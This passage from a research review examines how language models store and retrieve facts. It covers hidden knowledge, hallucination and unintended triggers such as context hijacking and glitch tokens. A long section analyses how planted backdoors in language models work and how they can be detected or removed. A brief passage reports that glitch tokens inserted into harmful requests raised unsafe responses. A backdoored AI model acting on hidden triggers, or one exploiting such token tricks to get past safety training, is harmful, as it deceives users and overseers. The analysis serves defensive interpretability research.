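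If a model names Paterson only after reading the text, it evidently has some information that the question alone doesn't elicit. The text might also help it infer the name, although the researchers tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess. A model that fails both storage tasks may still have stored the fact, since another cue might work.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that a model holds but does not express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then measured how well different scoring methods ranked the answers:

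K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Some of the methods used only the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gave to an answer being correct when asked to check that answer. Another method, a linear probe, judged answers from the model's internal activity. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. They say the model has hidden knowledge when the probe's K is clearly higher than that of every output-based method.

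One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs to rank. The model's output probabilities ranked three of them correctly, so K was 0.375, while the probe ranked all eight correctly. Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based method, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

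For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was right. For about one in six of these questions (9% of the total), the probe still ranked the right answer first. This suggests that sampling more answers cannot recover all the information stored in a model.

Such cases still explain only a minority of the errors. The models' standard answers, built from the most probable token at each step, were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose from the sampled answers plus the right one would have raised this to 32.0%, a net correction of about 14% of the errors. A better probe might find more, so the true share of errors due to failed retrieval could be higher.

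It could also be too high, because probes can pick up clues in the text of the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer text did at least as well as probes in the usual setting, where a model generates the answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared candidates for the same question, which removes differences between easy and hard questions but not every difference between the answers. In the Volvo example, for instance, one right answer repeats a word from the question.

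The same paper tested probes on a task where the answer text contained no clues: working out where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's output scored 0.59, while guessing would score 0.5. This is better evidence that models can hold information they do not express, but the model computes the ant's position from the prompt rather than recalling it from training.

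Some probes only show whether a model is likely to answer correctly. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) describes one that reads the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B before it answers, and that distinguished known questions from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.953. The probe could do this by detecting familiarity alone, and as the Karpathy example shows, a name can seem familiar when the requested fact is missing.

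A more direct test is to change a model's internal activity and check whether its answers improve. In *HACK*, this removed up to 22% of hallucinations about facts the models had consistently stated correctly when prompted directly, but less than 8% of those about facts they had not. This suggests that the intervention mostly draws on knowledge the model already has, though most hallucinations about known facts remained.

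Training data can show whether a model had the chance to learn a fact. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, whose training text is public. For rare facts, their probes reached 84% while the models' own answers reached 54%, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The two percentages come from different tasks, so the 30-point difference is not the share of facts that the models failed to retrieve. A model also may not have stored a fact that appears in its training text.

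### Letting the model reason first

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on the same questions with reasoning switched on and off. The researchers used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers relations such as authorship. Most of the questions ask for a single fact and need no chain of deductions. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3 32B on SimpleQA.

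Counting a question as correct if any of 100 answers is right also rewards varied guessing. A model that picked a random day of the year each time would hit a person's birthday at least once in about 24% of cases. The experiments with filler text are more informative because they score a single answer. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with filler on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

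The filler contains no facts, so the model must already have had some information about the additional questions it answered correctly. Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which suggests that part of the gain came from extra computation. But on SimpleQA, the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

These results support failed retrieval in general more than they support wrong-key selection. The filler leaves the question unchanged, including any misleading keyword, and adds no clue that favours the right answer. Extra computation might still change which key the model selects, but the experiment does not show that keys were competing.

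The content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled, removed those that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly if given facts about the other kings, but named the seventh king if given filler of the same length. In an associative memory, related facts could make the query more similar to the right key. Here they could also help the model rule out the other kings.

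However, the facts a model recalls while reasoning can be false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped mainly with facts that had passed a storage task. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models did not know directly, but less than 20% of the facts that had failed both storage tasks. The models' answers also became more consistent, which guessing a variety of answers would not explain. The models may still have inferred the facts instead of retrieving them, because a model that has stored a fact probably also has more related facts to reason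 from.

A model that fails to recall a fact even after reasoning may still have it stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, reasoning models do not reason in the best way for recall, and that further training can improve this.

### Sorting errors by type

Tong and colleagues tried to sort wrong answers by their apparent cause. For each wrong answer, they used a separate test to check whether the model had the necessary knowledge, and they sampled six new answers to the original prompt.

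To test a model's knowledge on ScientistQA, the researchers ask it whether a deciding fact is true of each of two scientists. Some models tend to answer yes for both, so the researchers divide the odds of a yes for the right scientist by the odds of a yes for the other. If a model gives yes a probability of 90% for the right scientist and 80% for the other, the odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. Their ratio is 2.25, which corresponds to a probability of 69%.

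The researchers average this probability over the deciding facts. They label the error wrong knowledge if the average is below 0.25 and missing knowledge if it is from 0.25 to 0.75. If it is above 0.75, they treat the knowledge as available and label the error context distraction when five or six of the new answers are also wrong, or unstable inference when two to four are. For TriviaQA, they use the same cutoffs but calculate the probability by comparing the right answer with a wrong one.

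| Type of error | ScientistQA, facts known | ScientistQA, all errors | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distraction | 56.95% | 34.71% | 11.20% |
| Unstable inference | 26.05% | 15.29% | 2.40% |
| Missing knowledge | 14.57% | 42.95% | 37.40% |
| Wrong knowledge | 0.00% | 5.40% | 47.60% |
| Unclassified | 2.43% | 1.65% | 1.40% |

Context distraction is the type that corresponds to wrong-key selection. If unstable inference also counts as failed retrieval, the total is 83% for the known facts, 50% for all ScientistQA errors and about 14% for TriviaQA.

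The first column is high largely because the researchers had already selected questions whose facts the model knew. Some missing knowledge remains in that column because they used an earlier test to select the questions. The TriviaQA column has a different problem. The model made those errors when the prompt included a retrieved passage, but the knowledge test left the passage out.

The label "wrong knowledge" also covers several possible causes. The model may have learned a false statement, leakage may have changed a true one, or a competing key may win both with and without the passage. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the labels afterwards, that the labels describe behaviour rather than causes, and that the percentages are not strictly comparable across benchmarks.

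### Why there is no single share

Suppose a model is asked about 100 facts. It always answers correctly about 60, answers correctly about another 20 only after reading the relevant Wikipedia text, and never answers correctly about the other 20. If a correct answer with the text counts as evidence that the model stored the fact, half of the 40 failures are failures of retrieval. If storage requires at least one correct answer without the text, none are. If a researcher first excludes the 20 facts that the model never gets right, all the remaining failures are failures of retrieval.

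The cutoff can matter too. If Tong and colleagues used a single cutoff of 0.5, their category of missing knowledge would disappear, and its cases would move into the others. Calderon and colleagues' main findings were less sensitive to the cutoff. When they required nearly all of a model's answers to be right, the strongest models still passed a storage task for almost every fact.

Differences between models and questions matter just as much. Calderon and colleagues found that the share rises from 13% to 58% as Gemma 3 models get larger. It would probably be much lower for all of these models on questions about private individuals, whose details rarely appear in training text. All these figures come from benchmarks, so they don't measure the share for questions people ordinarily ask.

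### Results that would change each view

It would be less likely that false answers usually come from matching the wrong key if removing the misleading keyword helped no more than adding filler, or if most wrong answers stayed wrong whatever cue the model was given, on questions that weren't chosen because the model knew the facts. Anyone who attributes most errors to missing facts has to explain why reasoning recovers so many more stored facts than unstored ones. The best available explanation is that the model infers the answers from related knowledge, but that explanation would fail if the same difference appeared for facts that nobody could infer.

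Researchers could create such facts by inventing birthdays for fictional people, then teaching a model some of them and withholding the rest. They could then ask about everyone directly, after the text used in training, and after letting the model reason. If missing facts are the main problem, the errors should concentrate on the withheld people, and no cue should raise accuracy on them much above 1 in 365. If a wrong key outweighs the right one, the model should also make errors about people it was taught, and removing a competing cue should bring back their right birthdays. If leakage is the cause, the wrong dates should often belong to people with similar names. If the original cue brought back the right dates as reliably as before, without any change to the weights, that would be evidence that overlapping keys had not destroyed the stored facts.

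## Whether a backdoor is a stored pair or a route into existing abilities

Hallucinations are hard to study partly because researchers rarely know in advance which cue will lead to which false statement. With a planted backdoor, they know both the trigger and the behaviour it should produce, so they can look for the connection between them.

If a backdoor is a stored pair, it wrongly binds a rare trigger (the key) to the planted behaviour (the value). If it is a route into existing abilities, the trigger switches on something the model could already do, such as writing in French, and only the link is new. This affects repair, because a defender could delete a stored behaviour but could not delete French from a bilingual model without ruining it.

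### A trigger with a behaviour attached

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats planting a backdoor as a kind of knowledge editing and compares the shortcut from trigger to output with a key-value pair in a feed-forward layer. The key is the activity inside the layer at the trigger's position, much as in Meng and colleagues' work. The comparison is imperfect because a trigger has to work in any text, while its key changes a great deal with the surrounding words. Li and colleagues therefore describe one backdoor as several pairs that lead to the same output. A backdoor written into the weights as pairs is poor evidence of how models store the backdoors they learn from examples.

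Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied learned backdoors. Their smallest models had 338,000 parameters and three layers, and produced strings of words without grammar. A positive word normally led to more positive words, but one particular positive word, the trigger, led to negative ones. After the trigger, negative words made up 35% of the ten highest-scoring next words in a model whose vocabulary had only positive and negative words, and 23% in one that also had neutral words.

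They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average output on text without the trigger. Doing this to any of the three feed-forward layers reduced the share to zero, while doing it to the second attention layer raised it to 44% and 63%. The trigger's embedding, the vector that represents the word when it enters the network, also seems to matter. After the first layer, inputs containing the trigger formed their own cluster, although the trigger was itself a positive word.

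Lamparth and Reuel also replaced feed-forward layers with much simpler ones of the form

Ah = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

where h is the vector entering the layer, each aᵢ is one of the main directions in which the original layer's output varied, and σᵢ is an adjustable scale. This is a Kohonen memory in which each pattern is its own key. A single term was enough to restore the 35% in the simpler model, and changing its scale moved the share between 0 and 42%. The researchers had tuned the scales to reproduce the original behaviour, so the match alone proves little. But when they replaced an attention layer in the same way, changing the scales had only a small effect.

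The results were less clear in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters and had a backdoor that produced toxic text. A classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Averaging out the second and third feed-forward layers lowered the toxicity of triggered text to 0.12, and simple two-term replacements raised it only to 0.19. Some of the backdoor must therefore lie elsewhere, possibly in attention. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that attack success fell by 38% to 60% when single attention heads in certain layers had to spread their attention evenly over the preceding text.

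A finished backdoor may also be located in different parts of the model from those that training needed to change. Averaging out components after the eighth layer of GPT-2 Medium had little effect on the finished backdoor. But when Lamparth and Reuel froze the feed-forward layer at position 13, 16 or 22 during the poisoned training, the backdoor was less than half as strong. They caution that their findings do not cover backdoors made by editing weights directly, the kind that most resembles stored pairs.

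Even the smallest models partly fit the view that a backdoor is a route into existing abilities. They could already continue a run of negative words, so the feed-forward layers only had to move the model's state from the trigger's cluster towards the negative cluster.

### Swapping the parts of an explicit memory

The key, the value and the strength of a pair are hard to change separately in an ordinary feed-forward layer. Each layer's query depends on all the layers before it, so a change early in the network alters the queries that later layers receive. The layer's output also mixes the values of many pairs.

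Some newer models have a memory with more clearly separated parts. In the Engram design, which *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers in large tables. The same tokens always lead to the same rows. The rows together form a vector e, and trained matrices turn it into a key, k = Wₖe, and a value, v = Wₒe. Leaving out a smoothing step, the memory adds αv to the residual stream, where

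α = σ(h·k/√d)

The vector h is the model's current state. The model first rescales h and k to a standard size, and σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. The number α is called the gate. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the rows do not depend on the current state, and that the gate reduces their contribution when it conflicts with the context. Such memories are already used at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram modules.

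An Engram memory finds its rows by address, so it is not purely associative. Similar phrases generally lead to unrelated rows, which leaves much less room for leakage between neighbours. Only the gate compares a key with a query. These features make the memory easier to analyse, but they also mean that results about Engram may not hold for feed-forward layers.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, used a four-layer model with 14.2 million parameters and an Engram memory in every layer. The model had to choose one of five tools, and the first token of the input determined the right one. A backdoor confined to the memory made the model choose a particular wrong tool on 96.6% of inputs containing a trigger. Each of these inputs was paired with one that was identical except that it lacked the trigger. The researchers changed one part of the memory at a time and left the trigger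 in place.

| Change to the memory | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Row numbers taken from the twin without the trigger | 0.13% |
| Clean rows in place of the altered ones | 0.15% |
| Gates closed over the trigger | 0.32% |
| Altered values with clean gates | 95.07% |
| Clean values with altered gates | 8.9% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. Backdoor training could have changed the values, the gates or both, and the values accounted for nearly all of the effect. The gates still had to be open, but the clean gates were open enough.

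Fogel and colleagues also copied all the altered memory outputs into a clean model, which then chose the wrong tool in 96.6% of cases. This result follows from the design. The clean and backdoored models were identical outside the memory, so copying all the altered outputs made the clean model perform the same computation as the backdoored one. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the memory is sufficient.

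A version of the backdoor that left every row of the tables unchanged still succeeded 90.3% of the time. It changed only the matrices and other parameters that process the rows, so the model handled the trigger's old rows differently. A wrong binding can therefore arise when the model converts an entry into a value, even without a false entry in the store.

This is the clearest demonstration that a backdoor can work as a stored pair, although it comes from a toy model whose backdoor the researchers deliberately confined to the memory. It does not show that the pair contains the whole behaviour. The clean model already selected each of the five tools in response to the appropriate first token, and the backdoor did not change the rest of the network. The altered value only had to make that unchanged network select one of the tools.

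### From a Latin phrase to French

Gaperon is a family of French-English language models with harmless triggers planted during pretraining for researchers to study. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved when a trigger switches a model's output from English to French. They tested models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They gave each model an English text with a fake trigger, then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger. If this made the first token of a French continuation more likely, the head carried information about the switch. To find the heads that normally encode the output language, they did the same with English and French texts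 that contained no trigger.

The two lists of top ten heads shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, whereas random lists would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of creating separate ones.

Some overlap would be likely on either view. Both tests look for heads that make French more probable, and heads near the output could do so however the model recognised the trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three most prominent shared heads are near the end of the network. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is so common in the training data that it has become something like a default. Even so, the causal evidence for the shared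 heads is weaker for French than for German.

### Following the signal through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they subtracted the average score of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French tokens. They then spoiled the trigger by replacing its embeddings with noise, and restored the original activity of one component at a time. The component's contribution is

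recovery = (restored score − spoiled score) / (original score − spoiled score)

The median score was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after the researchers spoiled the trigger, so a component that raises the score from −0.9 to 2.3 has a recovery of 50%.

The signal first forms in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information about the trigger at the last position in the text. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20% to 25%. The order of the three Latin words matters little. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, worked about 70% of the time. But when the researchers shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each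 word and then add the words together. The key would then be roughly a sum of three parts, which is the same in any order.

From layer 8 onwards, no feed-forward layer before the last makes a positive contribution, but the signal is still present, because replacing the state at the last position with a spoiled one at any layer stops the switch. This is less surprising in the later layers, since the model computes its next token from that position and the signal has to reach it. The last feed-forward layer then raises the scores of French words, with a recovery of about 62%. An attention layer in the middle of the network has the next highest recovery, at 22%, but its contribution varies widely between prompts.

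Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes recognised ordinary French in every layer, but they classified triggered text as English in most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the very end. The researchers infer that the signal travels in directions at right angles to those that normally distinguish the languages. A defence that checks the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

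Part of the inference is doubtful, for two reasons. First, the researchers could not find a consistent direction for ordinary French in layers 16 to 29, so the signal has no clear axis to be at right angles to. Second, the probes learned to recognise text that was already in French, while a triggered prompt is English text whose continuation will be French. A probe that correctly identified the language of the prompt would also classify it as English. There is still good evidence that the signal affects the output from places where these probes do not find it.

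### Features that recognise the trigger and features that cause the switch

A request for a French translation is a better comparison, because the prompt is in English but the answer should be in French. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) compared triggered prompts with translation requests and with samples of ordinary training text. They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity of the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models into features.

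Some features were active almost only on triggered prompts, so the trigger's signal is distinct from whatever normally leads the model to write French. These features appeared in attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream. To find out which ones mattered, the researchers removed features from triggered prompts and added them to prompts without a trigger.

Removing attention or feed-forward features rarely stopped the language switch. Features of the residual stream in a middle layer of the larger model had a much stronger effect. In one case, removing a group of them reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and adding a single feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. Removing features also lowered the share of German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding trigger features from the same series of tests produced no German.

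A component can thus respond perfectly to a trigger without passing on anything the model needs for the behaviour. Finding a feed-forward unit that responds only to the trigger would therefore not establish the stored-pair view, because the unit's value might not contain the planted behaviour.

When Antoun and colleagues built a list of features from text without any triggers, they found one that turned 93% of ordinary English prompts into German. The trigger features were evidently different from this one. They may act earlier and need further processing before they have any effect. The experiment could not settle whether the trigger eventually uses the ordinary German feature, because rebuilding the model's activity from this list of features was enough to stop the German trigger from working.

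The two triggers also appear to share part of their route in the larger model. In 13 of the 27 layers the researchers could compare, at least one feature responded selectively to both the French and the German trigger. They found no such feature in the smaller model.

### Removing one backdoor and watching the others

If several backdoors lead into common machinery, removing one might weaken the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), using six models with up to eight backdoors each. Two of the backdoors switched the language, two changed the tone to positive or negative, two switched between capital and small letters, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They trained each model to ignore one trigger and measured how well the others still worked.

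In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed the letters also largely removed the French one. The sentence backdoors mostly remained when any other type was removed, and removing the "Bob" sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. Further training on text without triggers did not weaken any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain these losses.

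One would expect this pattern if language and letter case are existing abilities that triggers switch on, while a fixed sentence is content that the model has to store. Bouger and colleagues offer a similar explanation, although they also suggest that the sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. The pattern cannot be fully explained by the model learning to ignore phrases of three rare words, because all the triggers had this form and the fixed sentences should then have disappeared too.

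The researchers also compared how each removal changed the model's internal activity. The more closely a change resembled the one caused by removing a given backdoor directly, the less well that backdoor worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. This correlation does not show that the backdoors shared a route beforehand, because two models that have both stopped writing French after the trigger will probably have similar activity for that reason alone.

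Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They examined seven backdoors in Qwen3 8B and used three of them to find five features whose activity changed most in at least two of the three. Several of these features also affected backdoors not used to select them. For example, one such backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96%.

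A second version of this backdoor was written into the weights with BadEdit, and suppressing the same feature reduced that version's success by only 42%. Another feature produced the misjudgement without the trigger in 89% of cases in the trained version and 10% in the edited one. These results suggest that the form a backdoor takes may depend on how it was made. Training could favour a route the model can already use, while a direct edit may leave something closer to an isolated pair. This is only one comparison, though, and the two versions may have differed in other ways.

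### What the stored value contains

Backdoors that switch a model from English to French rule out the simplest form of the stored-pair view. After the trigger, the French text continues the subject of whatever English came before it, and no fixed value could contain all those continuations.

A fixed value could still supply the signal to switch languages. Suppose the first entry of the model's state represents the topic and the second represents the language, with −1 for English and 1 for French. If the trigger matches a key whose value is (0, 2), adding that value changes (5, −1) to (5, 1) and (8, −1) to (8, 1). The value is the same both times, but the rest of the network turns the two results into French text on different topics.

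In that sense the two views are compatible. The evidence from Gaperon mainly revises the account of the value, which is a pointer to a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Fogel and colleagues' results fit this description, since their altered values worked through a network that had not changed.

The pointer account makes two testable predictions. A trigger should stop working if the ability it points to is damaged, and its signal should have a similar effect in a model that never had the backdoor. The first prediction has some support from the Gaperon models, where disabling the shared heads harmed both ordinary and triggered German. The second is harder to test in those models because the triggers were part of pretraining, so researchers would need a matching model trained without them.

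When a backdoor outputs a fixed sentence, however, the wording is most likely stored in the weights that changed when the model learned the backdoor. A model can presumably write "MY NAME IS BOB" if someone asks it to, but it has no general ability that a trigger could activate to produce that exact wording.

A backdoor can also combine a pointer with stored content. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors made the model reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Amplifying a single feature produced this reply on 98% of prompts without the trigger, and suppressing the feature cut the backdoor's success by 97%. The same feature affected backdoors with entirely different outputs, so it is probably a switch, with the sentence itself stored elsewhere in the altered weights. If so, suppressing the feature would block the usual route to the sentence without erasing the sentence.

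## Triggers that nobody planted

Some cues set off wrong behaviour although nobody intended them to. They come from the wording of a prompt, gaps in the training text or accidental patterns in fine-tuning data. If these cues work like planted triggers, each failure should be traceable to the stored pair, the choice between pairs, or the query.

### True statements that change an answer

GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". If the prompt first says that the tower is not in Chicago, the model completes it with "Chicago". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) call this context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, because a true statement that would not mislead a person changes which fact the model retrieves. Gemma 2B made the same mistake. Its instruction-tuned version made it only when the prompt also included a sentence about the Chicago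 river, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 made it only when the prompt repeated the denial several times.

The researchers tested these models on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 prompts that each come with a true and a false answer. They measured the share of prompts for which the false answer became more probable than the true one. Putting "Do not think of Guam" before a prompt about the Eiffel Tower raised this share, and repeating the sentence raised it further. True denials had a similar effect. A related word could be enough, such as "France" when the false answer was "French", so the models were not merely copying a word from the prompt.

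To explain the effect, Jiang and colleagues invented a task in which each token stands for a list of yes-or-no concepts. The context consists mostly of tokens that share concepts with a hidden answer, and the model has to name that answer. They prove that a transformer with a single attention layer can do this almost perfectly if the context is long enough. In their construction, attention gives every token equal weight, so it simply averages the tokens' vectors. The value matrix then acts as the memory:

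W = Σ_t e_t (Σ_s e_s)ᵀ

Here e_t is the vector of answer t, and the inner sum runs over its neighbours, the tokens that differ from t in exactly one concept. This is Kohonen's matrix again, with the answer as the value and the sum of its neighbours as the key. If all the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, an answer's score is the share of context tokens that are its neighbours.

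With three concepts, for example, the context 001, 010, 100 gives the answer 000 a score of 1 and the answer 111 a score of 0. Adding 011, 101 and two copies of 110, which are all neighbours of 111, lowers the score of 000 to 3/7 and raises that of 111 to 4/7, so the answer changes even though the matrix stays the same. In trained one-layer models, replacing the value matrix with one built by this formula did not reduce accuracy much.

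Context hijacking therefore looks like wrong-key selection. The weights stay the same, and the right answer returns when the extra sentence is removed. But the one-layer model explains why the word "Chicago" matters, not why "not" fails to cancel it. The construction ignores word order, so it cannot represent a denial.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, attribute the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In their account, each denial works as an example of a similar question with a different answer, and every layer adjusts the model's prediction slightly to fit the examples. They prove, for simplified transformers, that deeper models make finer adjustments and so resist the effect better. In GPT-2, two repetitions of "Rafael Nadal is not good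 at playing basketball" were enough to make the 12-layer version name basketball as his best sport. The 24-layer version needed eight repetitions and the 36-layer version eleven. But larger versions of GPT-2 also have wider layers, so depth may not be the reason. In-context learning also does not easily explain the effect of "Do not think of Guam", which contains no example question and answer.

There is little evidence on newer models. Among language models, Li and colleagues tested only GPT-2. *Memory vs. Context?* covers more models, but its prompts state a false claim, such as a wrong capital for Poland, so a model that repeats the claim may be following the prompt rather than recalling a fact incorrectly. The closest evidence comes from the ScientistQA questions, where recent models sometimes chose a scientist whom a denial had ruled out.

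### A colour that suggests an occupation

GPT-4o completes "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts that contain an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt that omits it. A completion counts as leaking if it is closer in meaning to the concept than the control's completion is, and a tie counts as half. If the concept had no influence, the leakage rate would be 50%. In 13 GPT and Llama models, the rate was 73% to 86% by one measure of similarity and 61% to 78% by two others. Llama models tuned to follow instructions generally leaked more than their base versions.

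The word "yellow" is in the prompt, so it can activate its own associations directly, just as the query (1, 1) activated two pairs with keys at right angles. Despite the name, then, this is not leakage between overlapping keys. It is not clearly wrong-key selection either, because the prompt leaves the man's job open and there is no correct answer to displace. At most, the colour has too much influence. The leak rate does not measure how much, since it counts a slight shift in meaning the same as a mention of a school bus. Some influence may even be good prediction, because a writer who mentions a character's favourite colour is quite likely to make use of it.

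The associative account does little more than restate the finding here. It would explain more if a word's influence increased with how often the word and the completion appear together in training text, but Gonen and colleagues did not measure this.

Idioms are a stronger case. After a sentence in which a woman gave a man "the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 described the envelope of his invitation as bright green. This is wrong-key selection between two meanings of the same phrase, since the words brought up the literal meaning when the sentence used only the idiomatic one.

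### Tokens that training left out

Developers usually build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, separately from the model, using different text. Its vocabulary can therefore include tokens that hardly ever appear in the model's training data. People call these glitch tokens because they can make a model hallucinate or produce garbled text. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". Others, such as "TheNitrome", are fragments left over from building longer tokens, in this case the username "TheNitromeFan".

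Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found a way to detect glitch tokens from a model's weights. In most of the models they examined, a training step changes a token's input vector only if the token occurs in the text, apart from a general pull towards zero in some training methods. The vector of a token that never occurs therefore stays short. For models that use the same vectors for input and output, they instead compare each token's vector with those of tokens known to be unused. Glitch tokens resemble these because training pushes the vectors of all tokens that are never the correct next token in the same direction.

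The researchers then checked the 2% most suspicious tokens. They confirmed a token if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when prompted to repeat it. In OLMo, this found 175 tokens, compared with 191 when they tested nearly the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary.

The training text matters as much as the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer and had 10 confirmed glitch tokens. OLMo uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it had far more. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer, had 200.

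An untrained token is mainly a bad query, because the queries to feed-forward layers start from its vector, though in attention it also supplies a key and a value. In the earlier example, the query (0, 0) overlaps with neither key, but the softmax memory still gives the second pair two-thirds of the weight because that pair is twice as strong. Most transformers also rescale vectors before each sublayer, which turns a short, untrained vector into a full-length one with a nearly arbitrary direction. This could explain why the results are erratic.

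If the fault is only in the query, a different cue should still retrieve the content. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, without changing the weights. In one example, a model described "fortawesome", an icon library, as a game about building forts, but gave a relevant answer after the replacement. Across ten models, the method repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens.

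Tang and colleagues define glitch tokens much more broadly than Land and Bartolo do. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and 12% to 20% of each vocabulary met that definition. Smaller pieces probably make spelling and counting easier for reasons unrelated to memory, but the method also repaired 82.2% of the tokens that failed the repetition test. Better evidence is that average accuracy in five models rose from 43.7% to 69.3% on questions about named things whose text contained glitch tokens, so the models must already have held much of the missing information.

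The repair depends on finding a good cue for each token. The researchers tried up to eight promising replacements and kept the best, whereas fixed rules for splitting tokens repaired at most 54% of them. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models responded unsafely in 23.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% after the replacement. The text was identical, so the difference came from how it was divided into tokens. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of the problem in newer models, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

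Here the key-value account explains why these tokens fail and why another spelling helps. Land and Bartolo could identify most of the faulty tokens from their vectors before testing them.

### Behaviour that responds to the wrong cue

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It had the right sum, but something about the question set off a habit of contradicting the user. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to how developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour. The prompts in a batch may share features unrelated to that behaviour. If the coding prompts are unusually formal, for instance, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

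The researchers searched automatically for prompts that set off a behaviour in the wrong context and kept 75 results for each model and behaviour. Unjustified contradiction appeared in 52% of the results for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search kept the prompts that produced the worst answers, so these percentages are not rates in ordinary use. Most of the failures persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts, which suggests they did not depend on exact wording. For Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, the researchers traced failures to particular patterns in the data and ran tests with some of the data removed.

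This is wrong-key selection in which the value is a behaviour. The description is useful when researchers can find the supposed key in the training data, as they could with Tülu 3, but for the closed models it remains a guess.

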